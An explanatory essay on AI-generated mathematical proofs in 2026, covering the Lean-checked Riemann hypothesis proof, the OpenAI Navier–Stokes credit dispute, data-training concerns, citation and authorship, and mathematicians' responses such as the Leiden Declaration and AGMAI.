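AI companies use proofs as a proxy for a model's ability. A correct proof that nobody understands still serves that purpose. This is the most precise sense in which the companies' goals and those of mathematicians are misaligned, and it holds even if no one at the companies is hostile to mathematics.

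### What the Riemann hypothesis states

The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected pattern. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, gives an elementary version in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. If each whole number n above 1 had a probability of 1/ln(n) of being prime, independently of the others, where ln is the natural logarithm, we would expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. The true number is 78,498, which is 129 fewer. If the hypothesis is true, the error up to n never grows much faster than the square root of n (1,000 in this example), which is about what chance alone would produce.

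The Riemann hypothesis is usually stated as the claim that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2. The zeta function extends the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … to complex numbers s. Each nontrivial zero adds a wave to the error in the estimated number of primes up to n, and the wave grows roughly like n raised to the power of the zero's real part. A zero with real part 0.7 would therefore cause errors of around n^0.7, which the hypothesis rules out.

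Levent Alpöge's proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function used to sort primes by remainder. For example, every prime except 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. The matching L-function weights the terms of the sum by +1 for remainder 1, −1 for remainder 3 and 0 for even numbers. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that, as a result, the count of primes up to n in each group strays from its estimate by only about the square root of n.

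### What 17 million lines of Lean establish

On 20 November Alpöge published a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code, but no paper. The code ends with five theorems that state the original hypothesis and the generalized one, and derives them using only Lean's three standard axioms.

Sutherland (2026), a mathematician at MIT, reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all the files compiled without errors on the day of the release. Sutherland then replayed every file through Lean's kernel. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, and Aaronson notes that past bugs allowed proofs of 0 = 1. Sutherland therefore also ran the complete proof through nanoda, a kernel that other programmers wrote independently in another language, and it accepted the proof in 28 minutes.

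The Lean and Mathlib communities used further checkers, including two whose developers have formally proved, assuming standard set theory, that the checkers cannot accept a false proof. They ran these checks on an exported copy of the proof with no executable code, to rule out malicious code hidden in the files.

The communities certified only the original hypothesis. For the generalized one, people can rely on Sutherland and Rubinstein, who both checked all five theorems. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran the checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on the university's servers and published the scripts so that anyone can repeat them. Together these checks leave no reasonable doubt that both hypotheses are true.

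They don't explain why. By the end of the first day, though, readers had mapped the strategy, which *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides into three stages. The first stage, which is the hard one, shows that a certain weighted count of primes stays below a bound only slightly larger than the square root of x throughout long intervals, from Y to Y^(3/2) for arbitrarily large Y. The second stage supposes that some zero has a real part above 1/2. Such a zero would make the count exceed the bound somewhere in one of those intervals, so it can't exist. The third stage uses symmetry to rule out zeros on the other side of 1/2.

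The hard stage relies on theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For primes up to x, it applies about √x of them in sequence, or about a thousand when x is a million. Claude suggested using a sequence of that length, and Alpöge expected the length to astonish other mathematicians. He had not mastered all the mathematics in the proof when he released it.

On 20 November, the most famous open problem in mathematics had a correct proof that no person, including its author, fully understood. This very strongly supports the premise that a solution no longer guarantees understanding.

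### Why the prose version exceeded 250,000 pages

Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released only Lean code because the written versions he had tried to produce ran to more than 250,000 pages. Most of that length had little to do with the new ideas. As with the unit-distance disproof, the Lean version had to prove known theorems that a paper could cite. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article from a Chinese AI news outlet, that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds tools, many of them from mature theories that nobody had put into Lean.

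The prose also included things that no mathematician would write down. Claude's version began with the statement that a number different from 1/2 must be larger or smaller than 1/2. Alpöge also suspected that he had built inefficient choices into the argument itself.

Volunteers tried to shorten the code by deleting everything the final theorems did not use. They could remove only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a complete rewrite made with Claude. It proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in an edition with explanations for human readers. The compact edition passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day. Jay estimates, very roughly, that it corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of mathematics.

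Rubinstein is also writing a guide in the style of a traditional paper, with help from Claude and models from two other companies. The second draft, dated 22 November, has 265 pages and covers only the zeta function. It reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler statements but does not prove any of them outright, so a reader still has to rely on Lean for the hardest part.

The proof became far more manageable within a week, which counts against the fear that nobody will understand such results. But Anthropic's staff and its model made the biggest improvement, after the volunteers' attempt failed. Mathematicians may come to depend on AI companies for readable versions of proofs as well as for the proofs themselves.

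### Masullo's human-written manuscript

On the day of Alpöge's release, a second proposed proof of the generalized hypothesis appeared, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had been checking it for months. Ravi Vakil, also at Stanford and president of the American Mathematical Society, wrote in *Hurried Announcement* (2026) that it was "so far looking good". He had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text before announcing anything, but after Alpöge's news he decided to post the draft at once.

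About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had found problems in the manuscript with the help of AI models. According to Number 10's blog post *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Conrad described it as "undergoing major revision". As of late November it was an unfinished attempt, so it had not given mathematicians a second proof. It also isn't a readable account of Alpöge's proof, because Masullo wrote it months before that proof.

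The episode is direct evidence for the medallists' complaint about haste. A mathematician lost the year of careful preparation that colleagues had planned for him because one company employee made an announcement. The episode also shows how useful formal proof is. After months of work by an expert, nobody could say whether Masullo's 940 pages were right, while the Lean communities certified 17 million lines in a day.

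### The AHM's statement

The Association for Human Mathematics responded on 20 November, before the certification, with its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It accuses AI companies of promoting a new set of values that puts the technical validity of statements above accountability, clarity and understanding. It says that nobody can reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that no mathematician can confirm it with full certainty. It adds that the Riemann hypothesis was valuable because it guided the development of large areas of mathematics, and that the announcement doesn't advance understanding in the same way.

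The objection about certainty held for only about a day. Independent programs can check 17 million lines, which no one could do by reading, and they are less likely than a referee to miss an error. The AHM was right that nobody fully understood the proof. Its claim that nobody is responsible for the proof is harder to defend, because Alpöge put his name to it and has promised to explain it, write it up properly and speak about it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, sees an advantage in having a human author whom other mathematicians can ask. A few hours after the release, it was too early to judge how much people would eventually learn from the proof.

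The AHM also has a political objection, which applies whether or not anyone understands the proof. It calls programs that can investigate deep mathematical questions "instruments of power" and wants democratic oversight of the companies that control them. It says these companies use milestones such as the Riemann hypothesis as "little more than publicity for the superintelligence that they wish to build", and it urges mathematicians to keep their research free of AI models and their owners. The Riemann proof illustrates the dependence it fears, because although anyone can check the result, Alpöge produced it with an internal model available only to people at Anthropic.

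### Learning from AI proofs

The simplest reply to the medallists is that mathematicians are already learning from AI proofs, and have sharpened and shortened the unit-distance disproof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through OpenAI's October theorem about the zeros of the zeta function within two weeks of its release, and one mathematician called the implications "staggering".

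The Riemann proof may be the best example. OpenAI's October release included an argument that rules out Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros of L-functions very close to 1. Alpöge recognized in it a version of a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov had developed for a related problem. Alpöge's own proof, finished about six weeks later, builds on the same method. He studied an AI proof and took a familiar idea in it much further, which is what the medallists say solutions to great problems used to make possible. Claude did much of the work, so the example is not purely human.

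Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, writes that the systems he has used already produce "beautiful new ideas" that go well beyond impressive calculation. Calegari (2026) calls OpenAI's October papers "atrociously written" but also finds "tremendous ideas" in them. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, he rejects the fear that AI will exhaust mathematics. He argues that a model that solved every problem in the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures in number theory, would no more have finished number theory than the periodic table finished chemistry.

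Aaronson agrees with the medallists that code is not enough. He writes that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, and he thinks this will probably take years because people "move only at biological speeds". Unlike the medallists, who fear permanent damage, he describes a delay.

Which of them is right depends largely on whether people can absorb results as fast as models produce them. Tao's post of 20 November ranks three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them:

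| Result | Written account on 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force | A human-readable proof |
| Blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force | A technically readable paper with a clear strategy, which still needs a proper write-up |
| The generalized Riemann hypothesis | None, only Lean code |

These were three important results in one day, and people could question their authors. OpenAI's October release contained 372 results. Specialists quickly analyzed the one about the zeta function because it was spectacular, but they can't give hundreds of others the same attention.

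Readable prose does not always solve the problem either. Torres summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is still correct, but a student who learned the written proof would not be learning the one the computer checked.

Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, thinks that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain it, including which steps are new and which are well known. A journal would normally return a badly explained paper to its authors, but OpenAI's papers left much of the explaining to readers. On 24 October, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) announced *oai-math-revised*, a project in which anyone from students to professors can help improve the papers. The project shows that people are willing to keep the ideas alive, as the medallists say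 they must, but it takes time that the volunteers could have spent on their own research.

The harm so far is a backlog and some rushed work. The evidence here does not show that AI proofs have used up problems that would have led to new mathematics. Whether the backlog keeps growing will depend partly on how good models become at explaining proofs, and the companies compete much less visibly on this skill than on famous problems.

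### The value of knowing what is true

The medallists' phrase "true/false" understates how useful a proof is to people who never read it. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then". Now that the hypothesis has been proved, the conclusions of all those results are theorems.

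One example is a fast test for prime numbers that Gary Miller published in 1976. His guarantee that it never classifies a composite number as prime depended on the generalized Riemann hypothesis. That guarantee now holds, whether or not anyone understands Alpöge's proof.

The practical gain is smaller than this suggests. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and since 2002 they have had another fast test that does not depend on it. Aaronson thinks the October theorem about the zeta function already had most of the consequences for number theory. Yates himself doubts that the proof will change many people's lives.

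Mathematicians can also stay interested in a question after it is settled. They had known since 1896 roughly how many primes there are below any large number, yet in 1949 Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found a proof that avoids complex numbers. The work helped Selberg win a Fields Medal. If the profession still rewards better proofs of known theorems, a computer-checked proof can start the search for an explanation. The medallists could reply that mathematicians would struggle to find explanations for hundreds of new theorems a month.

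### Students and what mathematics rewards

The medallists call students and ideas the most precious resources of their profession. Supervisors often choose a student's problem mainly for the skills the student will develop by working on it. A good thesis problem is new but within reach of someone with a few years of training. That description also roughly fits the problems a model can solve cheaply. If someone publishes a model's solution first, the student can still learn by working on the problem, but may have nothing to publish and so a weaker case for a job.

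Maggi (2026), in *Will it be a golden age or a dark age for mathematics*, describes two ways AI could affect the field. In the dark age, scientific output rises spectacularly in the short term while independent human science declines. In the golden age, universities use AI to train a new generation of experts and keep their intellectual independence. Buckmaster (2026), who worked with Alpöge on the Navier–Stokes equations, is more hopeful in *Mathematics is a subject for the young*. He expects today's graduate students and postdocs to shape the future of the field if older mathematicians protect young researchers' ideas and recognize their contributions.

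Sahai worries about motivation. As an undergraduate, he knew students who could understand the mathematics but took much longer than the best in the class, and almost all of them gave up on research. He expects every mathematician to feel unable to keep up with AI. In his title, he bets that the field will need more people anyway, but students may give up as his classmates did.

The mechanism is plausible, particularly for jobs, but all of these are predictions. None of these writers offers data on whether students have left mathematics, chosen different problems or learned less. A doctorate takes several years, and the medallists published their declaration less than three months before December 2026.

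Mathematicians could change how they hire and give credit. Calegari argues that they should put their effort into hiring, publishing and teaching, because they have far more control over these than over trillion-dollar companies. Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown videos, proposes giving new "motivated explanations" the kind of credit that new proofs have had. A motivated explanation introduces a definition only after the reader has seen the problem it solves, whereas a proof can start with a definition that seems to come from nowhere. The explanation may also begin with a natural idea that turns out to be wrong.

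Such work has had low status. Timothy Gowers estimates that he spent about half his working time for five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a collection of expert introductions to the main fields. He said that people with a Fields Medal feel freer to take on such projects, and Sanderson thinks it is a shame that anyone should need a medal to feel that freedom.

Explanations would also be a proxy, and people could learn to write ones that only look illuminating. Models can help write explanations too, as Rubinstein's guide shows. Sanderson accepts that judging them is partly subjective: "There will never be Lean for motivated explanations." This subjectivity makes explanations harder to grade, but also harder for a company to turn into a benchmark.

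Tao has also been trying to change what people use the models for. In *Math 2.0* (2026), a lecture from October, he blamed the current state of the field on an "excessive emphasis on automated solving of open problems by AI" and proposed using AI to support the mathematical community and its understanding. Eleven days later, in *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026), he invited readers to use AI to explore the arguments against Siegel zeros through an older problem in number theory. The aim is for people to understand those arguments better, which another proof from a model would not achieve by itself.

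## Disputes over credit and unpublished work

A company that tests a model on a live research problem is competing with the people already working on it. A mathematician who has spent a year on an open problem may lose the chance to solve it first, a risk that doesn't arise when a model is tested on old olympiad questions. The company also has far more computing power. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI's representatives said a customer would have paid $15 million for an effort like its 88-hour run on the Navier–Stokes equations. That run led to a public dispute with two mathematicians who had been using OpenAI's tools. One of them, Levent Alpöge, works for Anthropic, OpenAI's biggest competitor.

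### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent about a year extending the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had obtained blowup in fluids under a force that was not smooth. They relied heavily on Claude and on OpenAI's Codex. On 15 August 2026 they obtained blowup under a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and by 22 August they had verified the proof in Lean. They held it back because the text was almost unreadable. Tao (2026) reports in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that they called it "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics". They spent the next few weeks rewriting it.

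On 1 September OpenAI's staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and set their new model to work on the open ones. "We were curious if ours could do it too," chief executive Sam Altman later wrote, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*.

Buckmaster had heard a rumour too, and on 3 September he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI to correct it, explaining that his work with Alpöge was a personal collaboration, independent of both their employers. An anonymous Belgian researcher recounts this in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026). According to OpenAI, its agents had been running for about two days by then. They finished their Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September.

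The two sides spoke on 6 September, and their accounts differ. OpenAI says it believed that the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes, so it offered to release the results together and to recognize the pair's priority in a joint announcement. It says it learned only after making this offer that their result was about the Euler equations. Buckmaster describes two offers. Under one, the pair would publish their Euler result and OpenAI would publish Navier–Stokes the next day. Under the other, he alone would write the Navier–Stokes paper and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had found the proof.

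Buckmaster also alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical research, wanted Alpöge excluded because of his employer. He claims that when he said he would go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck has called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

Scientific American reports that Buckmaster posted the pair's results at 11:58 p.m. Eastern time on 7 September, with a statement of what had happened. He apologized for the quality of the papers and called one "AI slop". OpenAI published its proof about 12 hours later.

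The dispute raises four questions: who was first, whether OpenAI took an idea, whether researchers can trust an AI company with unpublished work, and how a model's proof should cite earlier papers. Much of the coverage reduces these to whether OpenAI stole a proof.

### Who was first

The two sides largely agree on the order of events. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair were first for the Euler equations with a force and claims that it was first for Navier–Stokes with a force.

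| Equations | Outside force | Who announced a blowup, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Euler | Smooth | Buckmaster and Alpöge, 7 September 2026 |
| Euler | None | OpenAI, 8 September; Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu released their own proof on 20 November |
| Navier–Stokes | Smooth | OpenAI, 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes | None | Buckmaster and Alpöge, 20 November |

On 7 September the pair also believed they had a blowup for an easier version of Navier–Stokes with weaker viscosity, but they had not finished checking it in Lean. Formal proofs make priority easier to establish, because a dated file that compiles shows that its owner had a complete proof by that date.

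Dates don't show how to divide the credit between the people who finished a proof and those who found the approach that led to it. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Martínez-Zoroa said he was very happy for Buckmaster, though "it would have been nice to do this ourselves".

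### Blowup with no outside force

Who was first also depends on which version of the problem counts, and most experts cared about the one without an outside force. "The most important problem is unsolved," Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago said after OpenAI's announcement, Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* Córdoba defended using a force because every fluid we know of is subject to one. But OpenAI's force is finely tuned and unlike anything in nature. On 17 September, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without such a force.

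The proof that Buckmaster and Alpöge released on 20 November therefore had to take a different route, which Tao describes as one of the expected ones. It starts with a computer approximation to a discretely self-similar flow, a flow that keeps repeating itself on a smaller scale. If each repetition is half the size of the one before and twice as fast, it lasts a quarter as long. Infinitely many repetitions then take only 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 times as long as the first, and the speed exceeds every limit before that time is up.

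A computer can find such a flow only approximately, so the second part of the proof shows that an exact solution exists near the approximate one. A much simpler argument of this kind shows that 2 has a square root near 1.414. The square of 1.414 is slightly less than 2 and the square of 1.415 is slightly more, so the exact root lies between those two numbers.

In OpenAI's proof, the force could absorb any smooth error, whereas without a force the flow has to satisfy the equation exactly. The unforced result is also logically stronger, because a force of zero is smooth, so a blowup without a force also counts as a blowup with a smooth one. The reverse does not hold.

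The pair also released this proof in a hurry, although it came with a Lean version. Buckmaster said they could not risk waiting "after last time" (Shaw, 2026, *Tristan Buckmaster closes OpenAI loophole in Navier–stokes Equations proof*).

### Whether OpenAI took an idea

The Belgian researcher distinguishes three possibilities. If OpenAI used the pair's confidential drafts, it seriously breached scientific confidentiality. If its staff only heard that a particular strategy looked promising, the problem is fairness, because they could put thousands of agents on that strategy at once. If the model found a similar method independently, OpenAI did nothing wrong.

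The rumour of 1 September prompted OpenAI's effort, but the two sides disagree about whether the company knew anything about the pair's method. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI learned of their progress and adopted their approach. He regarded the use of a smooth force as "a bright red flag" because he knew of almost nobody else working that way. A tip about the method would have been valuable. When Tao explained the pair's work on 7 September, he thought their method was very likely to extend to Navier–Stokes.

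OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public. Bubeck told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models," according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

Several facts support OpenAI. The official problem has allowed an outside force since 2000, and OpenAI gave its agents every version of the problem. The agents could also read the web, where Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work was already available. The agents also proved the Euler blowup without a force, which the pair had not done. The close timing is weak evidence against OpenAI, since rival teams sometimes finish at about the same time. Tao (2026) noted that, "by sheer coincidence", a third team had just released an independent numerical candidate for Euler blowup, which still lacked a rigorous proof.

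The proofs themselves offer some evidence. Tao writes the equation in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy as N(u) = f, where u is the fluid's motion, f is the force and N is the rest of the equation. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa start with a well-behaved motion and add a fine ripple that changes the motion a lot but hardly changes N(u), so it needs very little extra force. After infinitely many ripples, each much finer than the last, the motion blows up.

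The difficulty is keeping the force smooth, which means all its derivatives must stay finite. Each derivative multiplies the size of a ripple of frequency n by about n. If the extra force has size 1/n³, its fourth derivative has size n, which grows without limit as the ripples get finer. For the force to be smooth, the extra pieces must shrink faster than any power of 1/n.

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* uses fine oscillations to keep the force smooth, whereas the other approach uses them to produce the blowup. In OpenAI's proof, the blowup comes from a single vortex that shrinks as it speeds up. When time τ remains before the blowup, the vortex's radius is roughly τ^(1/2), and its speed grows slightly faster than τ^(−1/2). Sustaining this vortex would take an infinite force in the ring of fluid around it. The proof therefore adds pulses to the ring on finer and finer scales.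 These pulses carry momentum and cancel the infinite part of the force.

This supports OpenAI's claim that the proofs "differ significantly". Quanta Magazine and Scientific American reported on the first day that the methods were closely related, which is also fair, since both proofs rely on a carefully built force and ever finer oscillations. But comparing the proofs can't settle the dispute, because a hint that a smooth force would work could have led to either one.

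The agents' timestamped messages to one another and the OpenAI staff's prompts would be better evidence. The company says it offered to show the pair all its prompts. An investigator would also need the staff's messages from the first days of September, because the staff decided which problems to concentrate on and which insights to share between groups. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation.

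The rumour had an effect even if it contained no mathematics. Tao wrote on Mastodon that a mere rumour can now trigger a huge AI effort to "flatten" a problem before the original project has reached its potential. He fears that mathematicians will respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves, which would reverse centuries of open science. Buckmaster's experience gives them a reason to do so, because the race continued even after he tried to correct the rumour.

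### Trusting an AI company with unpublished work

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on those sessions and was told only that the model did not look up user data. He has said, "I do not know whether our data was used."

OpenAI has given two different answers. On 8 September it wrote that it had accessed no specific user data to solve the problem, but conceded a small chance that its models had improved partly through "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products. The next evening it told the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system, including through training. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes both statements.

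The later statement is firmer but narrower. It covers the weeks around 15 August, when the pair made their breakthrough, but not Buckmaster's earlier drafts or anything Alpöge entered. If it is true, the drafts that mattered most played no part. The company hasn't explained how it became certain within a day.

De-identifying a conversation protects a mathematician's privacy by removing their name, but the conversation may still contain a new strategy, a sequence of lemmas or a diagnosis of the main obstacle. A model trained on it could learn the idea without any record of whose it was.

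OpenAI may train on drafts entered into a personal ChatGPT account unless the user opts out, but by default it does not train on enterprise customers' data. Live Science could not establish which kind of account Buckmaster had. His account settings would show whether OpenAI was allowed to train on his drafts, and the company's records of its training data would show whether it did. The public cannot verify what OpenAI says about this unless an outside auditor searches that data for passages from the drafts.

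Researchers have to choose their tools before any audit is possible. They can opt out or get an enterprise contract, but neither prevents the company from competing with them. Axios asks what happens when a company that sells research tools can also draw on far more resources than its customers. Under ordinary academic norms, a colleague who reads a draft in confidence doesn't race its author to publish. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it thought a similar restraint applied when it heard that others were close to a solution.

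### Citing earlier work

The first version of OpenAI's paper lists 16 references, including a 1757 work by Leonhard Euler and a 2019 work by Buckmaster and a colleague, but none by Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. The mathematician Riehl (2026) worked out from memory and an internet archive that OpenAI had replaced the file at 19:09 GMT on the day of release. She wrote that the original was a page shorter and did not cite the two men.

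theHigherGeometer (2026) asked whether nobody at OpenAI had thought to give the model a "please do a lit review" prompt. Buckmaster, by contrast, had credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas that made his line of attack possible.

Nobody disputes that their work came first, but it is unclear whether OpenAI's agents drew on it. A log of the pages the agents opened could confirm that they did but couldn't rule it out, because the model may have learned the ideas in training, and nobody can reliably trace a step in a proof to a particular training document. In the second round of First Proof, referees could spot uncredited borrowing only because a model had followed a published paper almost line by line.

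Citation should not depend on tracing the source, because mathematicians cite earlier papers both to acknowledge a debt and to tell readers what was already known and what is new. Whether or not the agents knew it, a reader of OpenAI's first version would not have learned that two people had already built blowups with a rougher force. The company can fix this by searching for the closest earlier work before it publishes, a task models do well. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of mathematicians and physicists, has since included citing earlier work in its rules for AI results.

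### Naming an author

OpenAI's paper lists "OPENAI" as its only author and describes the proof as "produced by an internal OpenAI system". The argument for omitting human authors is that a mathematician who signed the paper would seem to claim ideas that came from the agents. Readers might also conclude that the model had only assisted, which would defeat the purpose of announcing the result as a sign of AI progress.

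The Belgian researcher objects that a company's name on the title page hides who did what. People at OpenAI chose the problem, organized the agents and selected useful outputs, and the title page doesn't distinguish their work from the model's. The announcement describes much of this, but mathematicians will cite the paper for years after they have forgotten the announcement.

An author also has to take responsibility for a proof. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but readers may still need someone to explain a step, correct the account of earlier work or say where an idea came from. Alpöge has that role for the Riemann proof, although Claude did much of the work.

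If Buckmaster's account of the 6 September call is right, OpenAI offered to let him write up its result as sole author, though he had not seen the proof. He would have acknowledged the model's role, so the paper need not have been dishonest, but the offer is hard to reconcile with a principle against human authors. The offer would also have excluded Alpöge because of where he worked, which has nothing to do with who contributed to the mathematics.

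In the paper, OpenAI could accurately credit the model with the argument and still list which employees chose the problem, guided the agents and checked the text. The company did part of this for its ten results in August, when it said that its system had generated the arguments and that its staff took responsibility for their correctness.

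## Requests to stop, and rules for publishing results

Anyone who wants to use one of OpenAI's October results must first check whether it is correct, how much of it is new and how it relates to earlier work. With an ordinary paper, the author and a journal's referees do most of this before publication. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once and left much of the work to readers. Mathematicians have responded with a declaration, a set of publication rules, a call for a boycott and proposals for closer cooperation.

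### The cost of results in bulk

The second round of First Proof needed 30 specialists to grade 39 solutions to problems whose proofs run up to eight pages. At that rate, checking 722 manuscripts would take about 555 specialists, and some manuscripts are far longer, like the 199-page proof about the zeta function. Lean reduces the work, but OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for only 42% of its 372 results, which leaves about 216 for people to check. Someone also has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues reported four days after the release that nobody had yet done so.

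The company doesn't pay for this reading. By the same group's rough estimate, the computing for an average successful attempt cost $100 to $1,000, and a university pays more than that for a week of a specialist's time. Economists call such a cost, which one party's decision imposes on others, a negative externality.

Programmers use "technical debt" to mean the extra work that they or others will have to do later because they took shortcuts to finish quickly. Cohn (2026), a mathematician at MIT, argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people can't avoid such a debt by using answers without understanding them. Someone who lacks the relevant understanding, he writes, can't work out what they need to know. If he is right, the debt also falls on scientists and engineers who only want to apply the theorems.

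Mathematicians also object to serving as an audience for marketing. Few people can judge a proof about the zeta function, so everyone else relies on what specialists say. Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human would have won an instant Fields Medal for the October theorem. This was an honest expert opinion, but it was also better publicity for OpenAI than anything the company could have said itself.

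### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians began to organize before the largest releases. In September 2025, about 60 people from ten countries, including mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and historians, met at Leiden University to discuss the mechanization of mathematics. A working group of 16 then spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 June.

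The working group names several values that it thinks AI threatens. One is that a result has an author who takes credit for it and answers for its correctness. Another is that people should be able to understand a proof without proprietary knowledge or equipment. A third is mathematicians' autonomy to choose questions by how deep they judge them to be. Companies might instead favour questions their systems can solve or, as Scientific American puts it in its report on the declaration, questions that showcase their models but have limited impact in mathematics.

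The group criticizes the use of mathematical problems as tests. It writes that companies announce results in press releases and blog posts, on "market timelines" and often without a paper that others could evaluate. In its view, the resulting coverage plays down earlier human work and misleadingly treats specific mathematical tasks as a measure of a commercial product's general reasoning. The group also notes that companies value mathematics because computers can check formal proofs, which gives a model almost unlimited feedback in training.

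Most of the recommendations are for people other than the companies:

- **Mathematicians** should disclose their use of AI, look for the sources behind its output and take full responsibility for anything they publish. They should also consider whether to use commercial AI at all, even if avoiding it delays a result.
- **Professional societies** should insist on peer-reviewed publication and support research laboratories that are independent of industry.
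- **Governments** should consult experts instead of relying on press releases, and should fund public computing. The group's heading for part of this advice is "Don't believe the hype".

The group notes that mathematicians have no recognized role in corporate decisions, so it asks little of AI companies. It wants companies' collaborations with mathematicians to meet the profession's usual standards and leave participants free to criticize company policy. It does not ask companies to stop testing models on open problems.

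The International Mathematical Union, the field's worldwide body, endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people had signed it by mid-June. According to The Next Web, the Fields medalist Peter Scholze said that he thinks about mathematics without AI and generally avoids reading AI-written text.

profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, a Substack post, objects that although the declaration states mathematicians' values well, its recommendations do more to protect the culture of mathematics than those values. Peer review shows what is at stake in this criticism. If its purpose is to establish that a theorem is true, Lean can often do that better, and insisting on journals looks like loyalty to a custom. But referees also judge whether a result is new, clearly explained and worth reading, which Lean cannot do.

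### How AGMAI began

The companies did not slow down after the declaration. OpenAI announced ten results in August and its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September. On 21 September, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, it wrote that the same internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, at a pace that surprised OpenAI's mathematicians.

OpenAI did not publish the solutions that day, so a doctoral student working on an open problem had to wonder whether OpenAI already had the answer. The company wanted advice on how to release the results and had approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. The mathematicians and OpenAI agreed that the mathematicians would set up an independent group instead, and they invited others to join, according to AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*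 (2026).

The group, known as AGMAI, has nine members: François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. Witten is a physicist known for his influence on mathematics, and Tillmann is a vice president of the International Mathematical Union. Several members already had experience with such tests. Gowers had examined OpenAI's unit-distance proof, Srivastava had helped organize First Proof, and Hairer had contributed a question to it.

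AGMAI publishes its recommendations and offers them to any AI company whose models could significantly affect mathematics. It has no power over what a company does. Hairer (2026) describes how the group protects its independence in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*. Members take no payment, and nobody else joins their conversations. They have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides technical, legal and communications support.

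That institute is linked to another AI company, Google, which lists it among the five original partners in its AI for Math Initiative, along with Imperial College London, one of Hairer's two employers. There is no sign that this has affected AGMAI's advice, which applies equally to Google and OpenAI, but a group that advises the whole industry should mention the link when it describes its independence.

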